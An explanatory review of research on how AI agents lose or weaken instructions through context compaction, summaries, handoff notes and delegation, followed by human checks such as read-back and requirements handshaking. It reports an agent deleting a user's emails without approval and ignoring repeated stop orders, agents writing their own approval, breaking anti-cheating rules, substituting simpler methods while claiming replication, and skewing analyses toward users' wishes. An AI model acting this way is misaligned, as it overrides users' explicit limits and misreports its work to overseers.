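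Agents make changes of their own to the methods they are given. *ReplicationBench* (2025) found that they deliberately implemented a simpler version of a method even when they had the complete procedure. The models it tested are now old, but *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) still describes agents that count results from a substitute method as a successful replication. To address this, the 2026 paper has the agent keep a separate record of the evidence for each claim and runs checks on those records.

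An agent can reproduce a published number without using the right method. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), one agent got almost exactly the published figure from the wrong subset of the data. The opposite problem is more common in *RECLAIM*. In 63 of 400 runs, agents rebuilt a method but never checked whether it gave the published result. Stronger agents did this just as often.

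*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on reusing neuroscience data. It has a separate category for cases where the agent made a wrong assumption about what the data mean and never checked it against the raw data, its documentation or the analysis code. It recommends that researchers publish working analysis code with their data, because the code shows how they meant the data to be read.

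### False premises and expected answers

A user may also ask for a proof of something false. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove mathematical claims that recent papers had refuted. On the August 2026 set, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved one, but the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, sometimes did.

The strongest models can therefore reject a false premise when reasoning alone can expose it, at least when the request is to "try". But reasoning alone can't show that a bank has already charged a customer, because it would be just as consistent for the payment to have failed. The agent has to open the log to find out, and it has less reason to do so when the user is confident.

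*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) recommends treating a user's unverified explanation of a technical problem as one possible cause to investigate, not as evidence for it. In the checkout example, the timeout is an observation, while "the payment failed" is an explanation the agent should test.

A user's expectations can affect an agent's analysis even when the user says nothing false. In *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), models acting as analysts were given data containing effects of a known size, and their estimates moved away from the true effect and towards the result the user seemed to want. More capable models were more susceptible, possibly because they are better at picking up hints. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposite beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data and question. Those agents were playing a person who held the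 belief, so the experiment doesn't show how much a user's passing remark would influence them.

### A false summary beside the true records

An agent with access to the original records may still rely on a summary. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with 100 research questions. To answer one of them, an agent had to find the supplier that had a valid safety certificate and had delivered all its March shipments on time. No single document stated the answer, so the agent had to combine certificates, schedules and arrival records. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking trade article that named the wrong supplier.

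| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% |

The true records were still available. In a closer analysis, GPT-5.4 found at least one of them for every question, but it searched less, and the number of questions for which it found a complete set fell from 45 to 16. When the researchers gave it all the records, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly despite the false summary. It could work out the answers, but it usually stopped searching once it found a document that contained one.

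A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's correct answers from 12 to 28. Instructions to distinguish high-level summaries from the underlying records raised them to 64 and 67. The researchers wrote these instructions knowing what the trap was, so the gains probably overstate what a user could achieve. The benchmark is also unusually adversarial, because the only document that answers the question directly is always false. Most summaries at work are mostly right, so an agent that trusts them will be wrong much less often than in this benchmark.

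In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote long reports on open questions. One misleading document raised the share of reports that adopted its false conclusion from 0% to an average of 54.7%. When the document was present before the research began, as a user's own account would be, the share was 40.5%. The study used only documents that five models with web search all judged misleading when asked directly. Three of those models also powered the research agents, so the agents adopted conclusions that their own models could identify as false when checking was their only task.

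### Accurate quotations and wrong claims

Summaries of research can also mislead without containing an invented fact. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models stated broader conclusions than the research supported in 26% to 73% of cases, and asking for accuracy did not prevent this. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for human-written ones. The newer models tended to generalise less accurately than the earlier ones. An agent that plans an experiment from such a summary may apply a treatment to patients or data that the study never covered.

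A second agent can catch many of these errors if it opens the source. In a test of *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system that writes and checks papers, the researchers changed some citations to point to the wrong paper and broadened some claims beyond their evidence, such as by extending a result on one dataset to two. The checking agents caught every planted error in all three repetitions. They raised two false alarms about unaltered claims and none about unaltered citations.

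That check works because the sentence and the cited paper don't match. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a case where they match. The system uses a research group's own collection of papers to answer questions, and it must quote the sentence that supports each answer. Suppose the agent needs to open a paper but doesn't know its DOI, the identifier for a publication, and makes up a plausible one. If that DOI belongs to a different paper, the agent reads the wrong paper and quotes it accurately. The quotation is real and supports the answer, so no check detects that the user asked about another paper.

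Fischer and colleagues present this as the worst case and do not report how often it happens. But they measured a related error, in which the agent quotes a real sentence from the right paper but misunderstands it. They found this error in about 9% of the system's answers.

Their system accepts titles so that the agent doesn't need to invent a DOI, which reduces the risk of opening the wrong paper. It also records any DOI that appears in neither the user's message nor an earlier search result, because a person reading the agent's log can't spot a wrong DOI at a glance as they could a wrong title.

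## Summaries that agents write for each other and for themselves

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, without her approval. Yue had asked the agent, an open-source assistant named OpenClaw, to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes a screenshot of the exchange. Within about three minutes, Yue asks the agent what it is doing and then tells it three times to stop. It keeps running commands, including one meant to delete everything older than 15 February that isn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that hundreds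 of emails were lost.

Unlike the users in the previous section, who lacked a fact or had one wrong, Yue had stated the rule correctly, and the agent had received it. She wrote that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, which lost the original instruction. We can't confirm this from the screenshot, because it doesn't include the summary that replaced the history. A lost instruction would explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it carried on after three new messages telling it to stop.

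### What happens during compaction

An agent's working history holds the user's messages, the model's replies, every tool call and everything the tools return, such as the full text of each email. The program that runs the agent checks this history's length as it grows. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most such programs act when the history fills 90–95% of what the model can read at once. The program then asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far. It removes the old history from the model's view and starts again with the general system instructions, the summary and a message telling the model to continue.

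A rule in the system instructions survives this process automatically, but a rule that the user typed in a message survives only if the summary repeats it.

The summary is much shorter than the history it replaces. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three summarisers reduced histories of about 100,000 tokens to between 350 and 860 tokens on average. That is still enough room for a handful of rules, as calculated in the section on theory, so whether the summary keeps them depends largely on what the program asks the summariser to include. Anthropic's default request asks for anything that would help continue the task, such as its current state and the next steps, and doesn't mention rules. OpenClaw uses a request from another project, Pi, with seven fixed headings. One is for constraints and preferences, so Yue's instruction may have been lost even though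 the summary had a place for it.

### Recreating the incident

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's account. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails, too many for it to read without compaction, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and could delete emails without a confirmation step, so the user's instruction was the only protection. After compaction, a scripted user told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

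| Stage | Sessions with at least one deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated in the next message | 13 of 100 |

The 100 sessions are not fully independent, because they came from only 20 runs, each with one summary. The researchers continued each run with five differently worded messages. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions that followed from the five summaries that kept the rule, and in 28 of the 75 that followed from the 15 that didn't.

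The sessions after compaction were also further into the task, so the agent might have started deleting at that stage anyway. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the sessions in the third row of the table started from the same point with the same summaries, and restating the rule more than halved the number of sessions with deletions.

Restating the rule did not prevent all unapproved deletions. In one session, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. A damaged summary can also misstate the task. One summary changed "suggest what you would delete" to deleting promotional and spam emails. This contradicts the restated rule, which may be why some sessions still went wrong when the agent received both.

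### How often summaries keep a side constraint

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder", and inserted them one at a time into the first user message of long histories. A model then compacted each history, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the rule was still in the summary. On average, the rule was still there 17% of the time.

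That average covers eight ways of compacting, two of which had almost no chance of keeping the rule. One kept only the last five turns, although the rule was in the first message, and the other deleted individual words until 500 tokens remained. Without these two, the average is about 23%. The results also varied greatly with the summarising model, the request it received and the kind of history.

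| Summariser and request | Agent using tools | Long research task | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's request | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's request | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's request | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's request | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's request | 88% | 98% | 7% |

The low figures for chat may partly reflect how the researchers built the histories. Each one joined about 128 separate conversations, and a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first one as out of date. But the research histories were mostly single unbroken tasks, and the open-weight models lost most of the rules there too. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

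A rule's position strongly affected whether it was kept. In the tool-using histories, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's request kept 36% of the rules from the first user message, 57% of those from the middle and 80% of those from the last message before compaction. Stronger wording helped less. The same summariser kept 24% of plainly worded rules and 38% of those the user introduced as an important constraint. On the chat histories, adding an explicit request to preserve every user constraint raised the share of rules kept from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another.

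In one test by Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b, the model they tested most, could respond freely or call tools, and a judge checked whether it obeyed one of six rules. It complied 73% of the time when it could see the full history, including the rule, but only 32% of the time after compaction, hardly more than the 28% when nobody had stated a rule. When the researchers put the rule directly after the summary, compliance rose to 99.7%. Keeping the whole history would therefore not have been enough for this model, and an old instruction apparently needs to appear again close to the point where the model acts.

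In the proposed remedy, a small model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting constraint to a separate list, which the program adds after every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the constraints in the three kinds of history. In a test with two possible responses, compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

Most everyday rules will be harder to recognise than Wang and colleagues' test rules, which began with the words "For the rest of this session". The small model is instructed to copy only rules that clearly persist and to discard doubtful ones. It also looks for new rules only in user messages, so it would miss one in a policy document that the agent opened. As they describe it, the procedure adds rules to the list but doesn't remove them, so if Yue had later approved the deletions, the list would still have included the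 instruction to wait.

### Benchmark scores that hide the loss

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on longer tasks, using three benchmarks in which an agent works for hours: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program without its source code, and training a small language model. They varied how often compaction happened by changing the context length at which it began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest setting and two at the highest.

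The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the paper-reproduction tasks at the lowest setting, scoring 0.38 compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview compacted too rarely for its results to be informative. The results on training a language model varied too much to show any effect.

The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. The request for each summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues had a model check every summary for the three rules. On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of them, and the tenth omitted 1.93.

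| Model | Rules missing from a summary, of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

Each summary is based on the previous one, so a lost rule seldom returns, as we would expect from the section on theory. But part of the rise in lost rules between the first and tenth summaries may be due to which models wrote them. The two GPT models compacted more often than Claude, so they probably wrote a larger share of the later summaries, and they also lost more rules.

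An agent can lose rules like these and still score well because the score depends on whether the program works. After compaction, the agent can reread its code and notes on disk to see what remains to be done, but the rules were only in the first message.

This also helps explain why saving the full history did not raise scores. In one version of the experiment, the program copied everything to a file before each compaction, and the summary gave the file's location. The two stronger models scored about the same on paper reproduction as they did without the file, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower, at about 0.24. Most of what an agent needed to finish was already in its own working files, so the copy added little. An agent also won't search a long file for a rule unless it suspects that one is missing, and a summary that omits the rule gives it no reason to suspect that. The scores didn't measure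 whether agents recovered missing rules, so a saved history could still help with that.

When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on paper reproduction fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's score didn't clearly change. A team that tests a smaller summariser with one model therefore can't assume it will work with another.

### Which instructions real sessions lose

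Users in ordinary sessions add instructions as they go, and many of these exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions from the *SWE-chat* collection and used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge from another company.

Summaries dropped only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on what to change, such as leaving a file alone. In the refund example, compaction would probably keep the option of partial refunds but would be much more likely to drop the ban on changing the ledger module.

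The 81% here and the 17% in Wang and colleagues' study measure different things. Over a third of the constraints in the real sessions described the product itself, and an agent can hardly continue the work without those. The rules in Wang and colleagues' study were unrelated to the surrounding task, and weaker models wrote most of the summaries. Even so, a single compaction in the real sessions lost more than a third of the instructions about how to work or what to avoid.

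### Whether agents then break the rules

An agent whose summary drops a rule may still never break it, because the situation may not come up or because the agent would have behaved properly anyway. Salle and colleagues compared how often agents broke dropped and kept rules in both settings. In the program-rebuilding runs, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that came up again (29%) and 26 of 137 kept ones (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both settings, as expected, but either difference could be due to chance.

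Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs. In ten of them, it did so before the first compaction, while the rules were still in its context, so compaction can't have caused that cheating.

The mailbox experiment found a much larger effect, perhaps because of the task. An agent that has just listed hundreds of emails for deletion needs only one more step to delete them, and the lost rule was the reason not to take it. An agent rebuilding a program can usually keep writing code without being tempted to use the internet. Losing a rule is therefore more dangerous when the forbidden action is close to the agent's next obvious step.

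### A rule that is mentioned but no longer binds

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun and colleagues measured how often handoff notes between agents weaken a rule. The first section's example of a note that calls a security approval a formality comes from this paper. In each trial, a reviewing agent with the full policy identified a blocker, a condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it. A model then wrote the handoff note, and an executing agent chose an action based on the note, without seeing the policy.

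The researchers analysed 1,296 trials in which the reviewer had identified the blocker correctly, so any later loss came from the note or from the executing agent. The table compares notes that passed on the blocker directly with notes that changed it in different ways.

| How the note treated the blocker | Rule no longer binding in the note | Agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
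| Shortened it over several simulated handoffs | 97% | 32% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 77% | 61% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76% | 33% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65% | 29% |
| Cited a similar earlier case | 38% | 24% |
| Shortened it but kept a fixed format | 28% | 0% |

Repeated shortening damaged the most notes, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. This may be because leaving it open makes the approval seem like the executing agent's own decision.

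These rates describe notes written under deliberate pressure. The executing agent also had instructions to treat the note as authoritative and not to let a mere caveat stop it, which probably raised the figures in the last column. The models differed widely. In a smaller set of trials that included the undamaged notes, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning weakened the rule in 3% of notes and never chose a forbidden action. In the main trials, DeepSeek V4 Pro weakened it in 65% to 70% and chose the forbidden action in 43% to 58%, depending on whether it used extended reasoning. The tasks were synthetic, with a short list of possible actions. Models also did part of the scoring, although a separate panel of five model judges mostly agreed with it.

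Sun and colleagues tested repairs by giving 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, to executing agents again, with and without the repairs. The repairs restored some or all of the blocker's four fields (the order to stop, the unmet condition, who can settle it and the safe alternative).

| Change | Agent recognised the blocker | Agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
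| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| Restore all except the order to stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Restore all except one of the other three | 91–92% | 0% |

The order to stop mattered most. In a related test with newly written notes, adding only that order reduced forbidden actions from 81% to 0%, while adding only the unmet condition reduced them to 73%.

The full repair also changed the note's recommended action, which must have made the right choice easier. This can't be the main reason for the result, because agents did just as well when the researchers left out the safe alternative and so didn't change the recommendation. A more serious limit is that the researchers copied the missing fields from the original record, so the same repair is possible in practice only if someone still has that record and knows that the note differs from it.

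Another approach left the notes unchanged and told the executing agent to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95% of the notes still stated the rule too weakly. If a third agent receives such a note without the same instruction, it again risks taking a forbidden action. A team that checks only the final action will conclude that the handoff worked and miss the problem in the notes.

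### Details that never reach the sub-agent

*AppSci-Bench* counts losses of information that nobody deliberately caused. Srivastava and colleagues checked 292 attempts to build an agent and found 29 (9.9%) like the case in the first section, where the orchestrator had the field name "file_data" but never passed it on. All 29 were among the 126 attempts at tasks with attached files, so this loss occurred in 23% of the attempts where it was possible.

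Twenty-four of the 29 cases were in one task, reviewing documents for compliance. Its specification had no section on the format of incoming data. The specification for a similar task about customer calls included an explicit instruction to decode "file_data", and only one attempt at that task lost the name. The orchestrator's guidance called for clear instructions and relevant context, but not for copying names exactly. Someone paraphrasing a policy can often change a word safely, but a substitute for a field name doesn't work.

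Compliance agents built after the name was lost scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others. Part of that gap is probably due to differences between the models, because weaker ones lost the name more often. GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in 4 of 18 each, and Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it. Srivastava and colleagues also tested three of the models, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in their makers' own coding tools, and none of them failed to read an attachment there. In those tools, the agent that wrote the code could read the interface specification itself.

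### Details the orchestrator adds

A delegated request can also contain more than the original. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, gave models lists of simple factual questions, such as the release years of five titles. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web for the answers. In the others, an orchestrator that could not search had to pass the questions to sub-agents that could, except in one version where it could answer from memory instead.

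Delegation made little difference for facts from before the models' training ended. For more recent facts, the single agent answered 75% of questions correctly, compared with 66% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 64% when it could choose whether to delegate.

The orchestrators often added details to help the sub-agent, and when they didn't recognise an item, the details were usually wrong. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of a song with that title. The sub-agent correctly reported 2015. In another case, GPT-5 described a new novel, *The Calamity Club*, as a film. The sub-agent answered 1913, even though its search results mentioned the book and its correct year three times, and GPT-5 accepted the answer. When GPT-5 delegated questions about recent books and said what kind of work each one was, it was right only 4%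 to 6% of the time.

The original request gave only titles, so the orchestrator had to guess what they referred to. A single agent sometimes guesses wrong too, but it still has the original wording when the search results come back. The sub-agent had only the orchestrator's version, in which the guess looked like part of the question.

The delegating systems also lost information when sub-agents reported back to the orchestrator. When a website refused access, these systems answered 52% to 54% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 73% for single agents. The sub-agent returned only its final answer, so the orchestrator might send the next request to the same site unless that answer mentioned the failed visit. Telling sub-agents to report such failures brought only limited gains.

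Stojanovska and colleagues tested models that are now old, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions that needed little planning. Newer models may guess less, and delegation may be more useful on tasks too long for one agent to handle well.

### How much to pass on

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acting as orchestrator gives each sub-agent the information it needs and nothing else. A model that avoids omissions by sending everything to every sub-agent therefore still makes an error. Each scenario describes a team of two to six agents, such as a coder and a reviewer, and supplies 7 to 13 pieces of information. In half of the tests the model only assigns the pieces to agents, and in the other half it writes the agents' instructions. One piece in each scenario is a distraction, such as advice on formatting prompts, which is useful to the model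 writing the instructions but not to the agents receiving them.

The 33 models passed 17.2% of the tests on average, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 62.0%. A response failed if even one piece of information was missing or misplaced. The average response also sent about 2.2 pieces to agents that didn't need them, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5.5.

A fixed rule scores the written instructions by looking for distinctive phrases from each piece of information, so the results don't depend on a model's judgement. But *PerspectiveGap* never runs the agents, so it doesn't measure how much harm the extra information would do. A coder who also receives the reviewer's formatting rules may ignore them, while one who receives the reviewer's hidden tests could write code that passes them and does nothing else.

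An agent can copy some information exactly and still be selective about what it passes on. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, plan to give the coding agent the interface specification as a file, which would preserve names such as "file_data" without passing on everything else the orchestrator knows.

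## How people check that an instruction was understood

Copying a detail word for word preserves it but doesn't show how the receiver interprets it. People who depend on each other's instructions use several checks. Some product teams answer a requirement by describing what they intend to build. Pilots and hospital staff repeat an instruction back to the person who gave it. Engineers record which requirement a piece of work is meant to meet, so that someone can compare the two.

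### Answering a request with a proposal

At ABB, a maker of power and automation equipment, product managers sent requirements to development teams on other continents. The two sides could rarely talk informally, and they often discovered misunderstandings only when the teams put the parts of a product together. *Handshaking between Software Projects and Stakeholders Using Implementation Proposals* (Fricker, Gorschek and Myllyperkiö, 2007) describes a process for finding these misunderstandings earlier.

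In *handshaking*, the development team replies to the requirements with *implementation proposals*. Each one describes what the team would build and how that would affect the customer. It can also list the assumptions the team made when reading the requirements, its reasons for choosing the design, and questions that the product manager needs to settle. The process has three steps:

- The product manager hands over the requirements, and the team drafts proposals for the parts that matter most or would be hard to change later.
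- The two sides go through the proposals. The manager corrects misreadings and adds missing requirements, and the team suggests alternatives to designs that the manager rejects.
- Both sides update their documents to match the agreement.

In one project, a product manager asked for support for Cyrillic characters. The team proposed building part of a planned tool for configuring the user interface. The manager thought this would make the product less reliable, and he had never told the team that reliability was a requirement. The team then proposed Unicode fonts, and he accepted. The first proposal revealed the unstated requirement by showing him a consequence he didn't want. If the developers had only repeated "support Cyrillic characters", he would have had no reason to object.

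ABB and Danaher Motion Särö, a Swedish maker of navigation equipment for automated vehicles, used handshaking in ten projects that ranged from four to more than 50 engineers. Practitioners interviewed by two of the method's designers thought the improved requirements cut the cost of defects by about 40%. Before the first ABB project had finished, its members estimated a return of ten to fifty times the cost of the change.

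Delivery dates are a more objective measure. Four projects negotiated proposals for at least 67% of their planned work and missed their deadlines by no more than 12%. A fifth project did so for only 13% of its work and missed its deadline by 57%. The correlation is 0.95, but it depends heavily on the fifth project, and a team already short of time may also skip the proposals.

Each handshaking proposal took between three and 50 person-days, and teams found it hard to keep up the effort. By the fourth project in a row, they were writing fewer and sketchier proposals. Product managers then reviewed the proposals less carefully, and the missed deadlines and misunderstandings came back. The teams said that several projects with few misunderstandings had made them too confident, so they had packed in more features and left less time for handshaking.

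The agreements were also hard to pass on. Developers repeatedly accepted badly written requirements because they had already settled the meaning in conversation with the product manager. People who weren't part of those conversations, even experts in the field, then struggled to understand the text.

### Hand-off, analysis and discussion compared

In *Comparison of Requirements Hand-Off, Analysis, and Negotiation*, Fricker and Glinz (2010) followed one set of requirements through each of these stages. A product manager with more than 20 years' experience had spent half a year preparing 51 requirements for a system that manages software licences. An experienced requirements engineer had made sure they were well written. The architect was a student with six months' experience in software engineering.

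After each stage, the architect rated his ability to develop a system the manager would accept, where 60% meant good enough. Fricker and Glinz also measured how many of the product feature requirements he used in his proposals to justify the design.

| Stage | Architect's time | Self-rated ability | Requirements linked to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off meeting | 1 hour | 20% | 0% |
| Analysis and design, working alone | 64 hours | 55% | 31% |
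| Discussion of four proposals | 2 hours | 65% | 76% |
| Writing up the agreement | 4 hours | 70% | 76% |

At the hand-off, the manager went through every requirement and the architect asked two questions. After 64 hours of work on his own, the architect felt almost ready to run the project, although his proposals drew on less than a third of the feature requirements. If the manager had only asked him whether he understood, the answer would have been misleading.

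During the two-hour discussion, the manager added 35 requirements to the original 51 and withdrew none. Some of the new requirements explained why part of the design conflicted with his intentions. The architect changed seven of the 126 design decisions under discussion and added 35 more. The specification, carefully prepared over half a year, had evidently left out a good deal that the manager could state once he saw a design.

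This was a single case, and the discussion came after 64 hours of preparation, so we can't tell from the numbers what the discussion would have achieved alone. The architect thought he could have contributed more at the hand-off if he had known the field, which might have left less for the discussion to correct. Fricker and Glinz did not follow the design into development, so they can't say whether the finished system would have satisfied the manager.

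Handshaking also doesn't establish whether the requirements describe what customers need. Fricker and colleagues leave that to other methods. If the product manager misunderstands the customers' work, as some of the stand-ins in the field studies did, he will approve a proposal that fits his misunderstanding.

### Read-back in air traffic control

In a read-back, the receiver repeats the instruction, and the sender confirms or corrects it before the receiver acts. This takes seconds, but it fails if the sender misses a mistake in what the receiver repeats. Recordings of air traffic control show how often that happens.

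*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers 47 hours of radio traffic from eight US centres that direct aircraft between airports. Controllers gave 3,576 clearances, such as instructions to change altitude or radio frequency. Pilots made 27 errors when reading them back, and controllers missed three of these. Clearances with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors.

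Controllers elsewhere missed more. In *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998) report the share of read-back errors that controllers corrected in four settings:

| Setting | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Between airports | 89% |
| Airport tower | 63% |
| Approach and departure | 60% |
| Taxiing on the ground | 50% |

On average, senders caught 66% of the errors, so v, the fraction of errors a check catches in the theory section's formula, would be about 0.66. Pilots read back fewer than 1% of instructions wrongly, and senders missed about a third of those errors, so at most about three instructions in a thousand were left with an uncorrected error.

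These figures depend on what counts as an error. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, cite a study of approach control in which pilots made errors in 6% of read-backs and controllers left 92% of the errors uncorrected. They suggest a difference in method may explain the gap. Some differences between an instruction and its read-back are harmless. At Kennedy airport in New York, a controller told a pilot to turn right onto a taxiway, and the pilot left the turn out of the read-back. The controller didn't correct it, possibly because the pilot had the destination right and there was only one sensible way to get there.

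Cardosi and colleagues attribute many missed read-back errors to expectation. More than 99% of read-backs are correct, so a controller who is already planning the next instruction tends to hear a read-back as correct even when it is wrong. Handshaking deteriorated for a similar reason, because people who had seen few misunderstandings stopped looking for them carefully.

Vague read-backs are also easy to misunderstand. In one incident, a controller told a pilot to fly a heading of 270 degrees. The pilot replied that he was "leaving 310 for 270", meaning altitudes, but the controller took both numbers for headings. The aircraft descended and came closer to other traffic than the rules allow. Cardosi and colleagues advise pilots to say what each number refers to, so that the controller can tell how they understood the instruction.

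### Read-back in hospitals

Air traffic recordings show how many errors remain after read-back, but not how many there would be without it. Several hospital studies compare errors with and without read-back.

*Ensuring Accurate, Timely Medication Orders and Reducing Errors* (Mailman, Betcher and Semchuk, 2017) studied two intensive care units at a Canadian hospital. A team discussed each patient while one doctor wrote down the orders. On some rounds, a nurse then read the written orders back to the whole team. At least one medication order needed correcting after 11 of the 52 rounds with read-back (21%) and 55 of the 72 without it (76%).

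The senior doctor on each round decided whether to use read-back, so doctors who chose it may have been more careful in other ways. A single investigator collected all the data. But the difference is large, and the check took only 34 seconds per patient. Read-back reduced the median time the pharmacist spent sorting out errors after a round from 8.6 minutes to 1.1 minutes.

In a smaller study at Cincinnati Children's, doctors in training typed spoken orders into a computer. The hospital reported that errors fell from 9.1% of orders to zero once the trainees read each order back before entering it. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the baseline came from a five-day audit that the trainees didn't know about. It covered only 77 orders. If the later sample was about the same size, a true error rate of nearly 4% with read-back would still produce no errors one time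 in twenty.

Laboratories use the same check when they telephone urgent results. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, found and corrected 29 errors in 822 calls, or 3.5%. Asking the recipient to repeat the result and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes of staff time for each error caught. In a similar audit in Cape Town, 10.8% of 472 calls contained errors, mostly in the patient's folder number. Excluding folder-number errors, the rate was 3.8%. Neither audit could count errors that the caller missed.

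Staff don't always carry out the check. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* found that trauma teams confirmed 73.5% of spoken medication orders and 61.9% of orders for blood. Checking can become more common, though. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that pilots in approach and departure airspace gave full read-backs more than 82% of the time in 2004, up from 60% in a 1996 study.

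People can also pass on facts by talking that the paperwork leaves out. In *Reducing Errors in Transition from Acute Stroke Hospitalization to Inpatient Rehabilitation*, staff added a spoken handoff when stroke patients moved to a rehabilitation unit. They communicated the severity of the stroke for 92% of 52 patients, compared with 74% of 50 patients before the change. In both groups, the discharge document lacked the standard severity score for about half the patients. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

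### Repeating a wrong instruction correctly

Read-back compares what the receiver heard with what the sender said, so if the sender said the wrong thing, a perfect read-back repeats the mistake. When an air traffic controller fails to notice their own mistake in the read-back, Cardosi and colleagues call it a "Hearback Type II" error. In one case, a controller gave a heading of 200 degrees instead of 050 and didn't correct it when the pilot read it back. Such errors made up 18% of the communication errors in 386 incident reports. People file these reports voluntarily, mostly when something has gone wrong, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the errors are in ordinary traffic.

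The trauma study came after an incident in which a spoken order left out the blood type, which led to a young woman with O-negative blood receiving O-positive. Repeating the order exactly would not have caught the error unless someone knew that the blood type was missing.

Read-back can therefore expose a transmission loss only if the person confirming it checks it against something better than their own words. Cardosi and colleagues recommend that controllers check each read-back against the flight strip, their written notes on that aircraft. In the intensive care units, the nurse read the orders to people who had just taken part in the discussion, so they could notice omissions. A manager who relies on memory to confirm a subordinate's read-back of a policy lacks such a check.

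### Tracing work to its source

*Traceability* means recording which requirement each piece of work serves and where that requirement came from. A reviewer can follow these links in both directions. Fricker and colleagues' criteria for a complete handshake include that the proposals should cover all the requirements and the requirements should cover all the proposals.

A requirement with no work linked to it may have got lost, or it may be covered without anyone having recorded the link. In the licence system, 24% of the requirements still had no link after the discussion. Fricker and Glinz could not tell whether the design covered them implicitly, whether the manager would eventually drop them, or whether the architect still had work to do. A reviewer can use missing links to decide where to look, but someone still has to find out what happened to each requirement.

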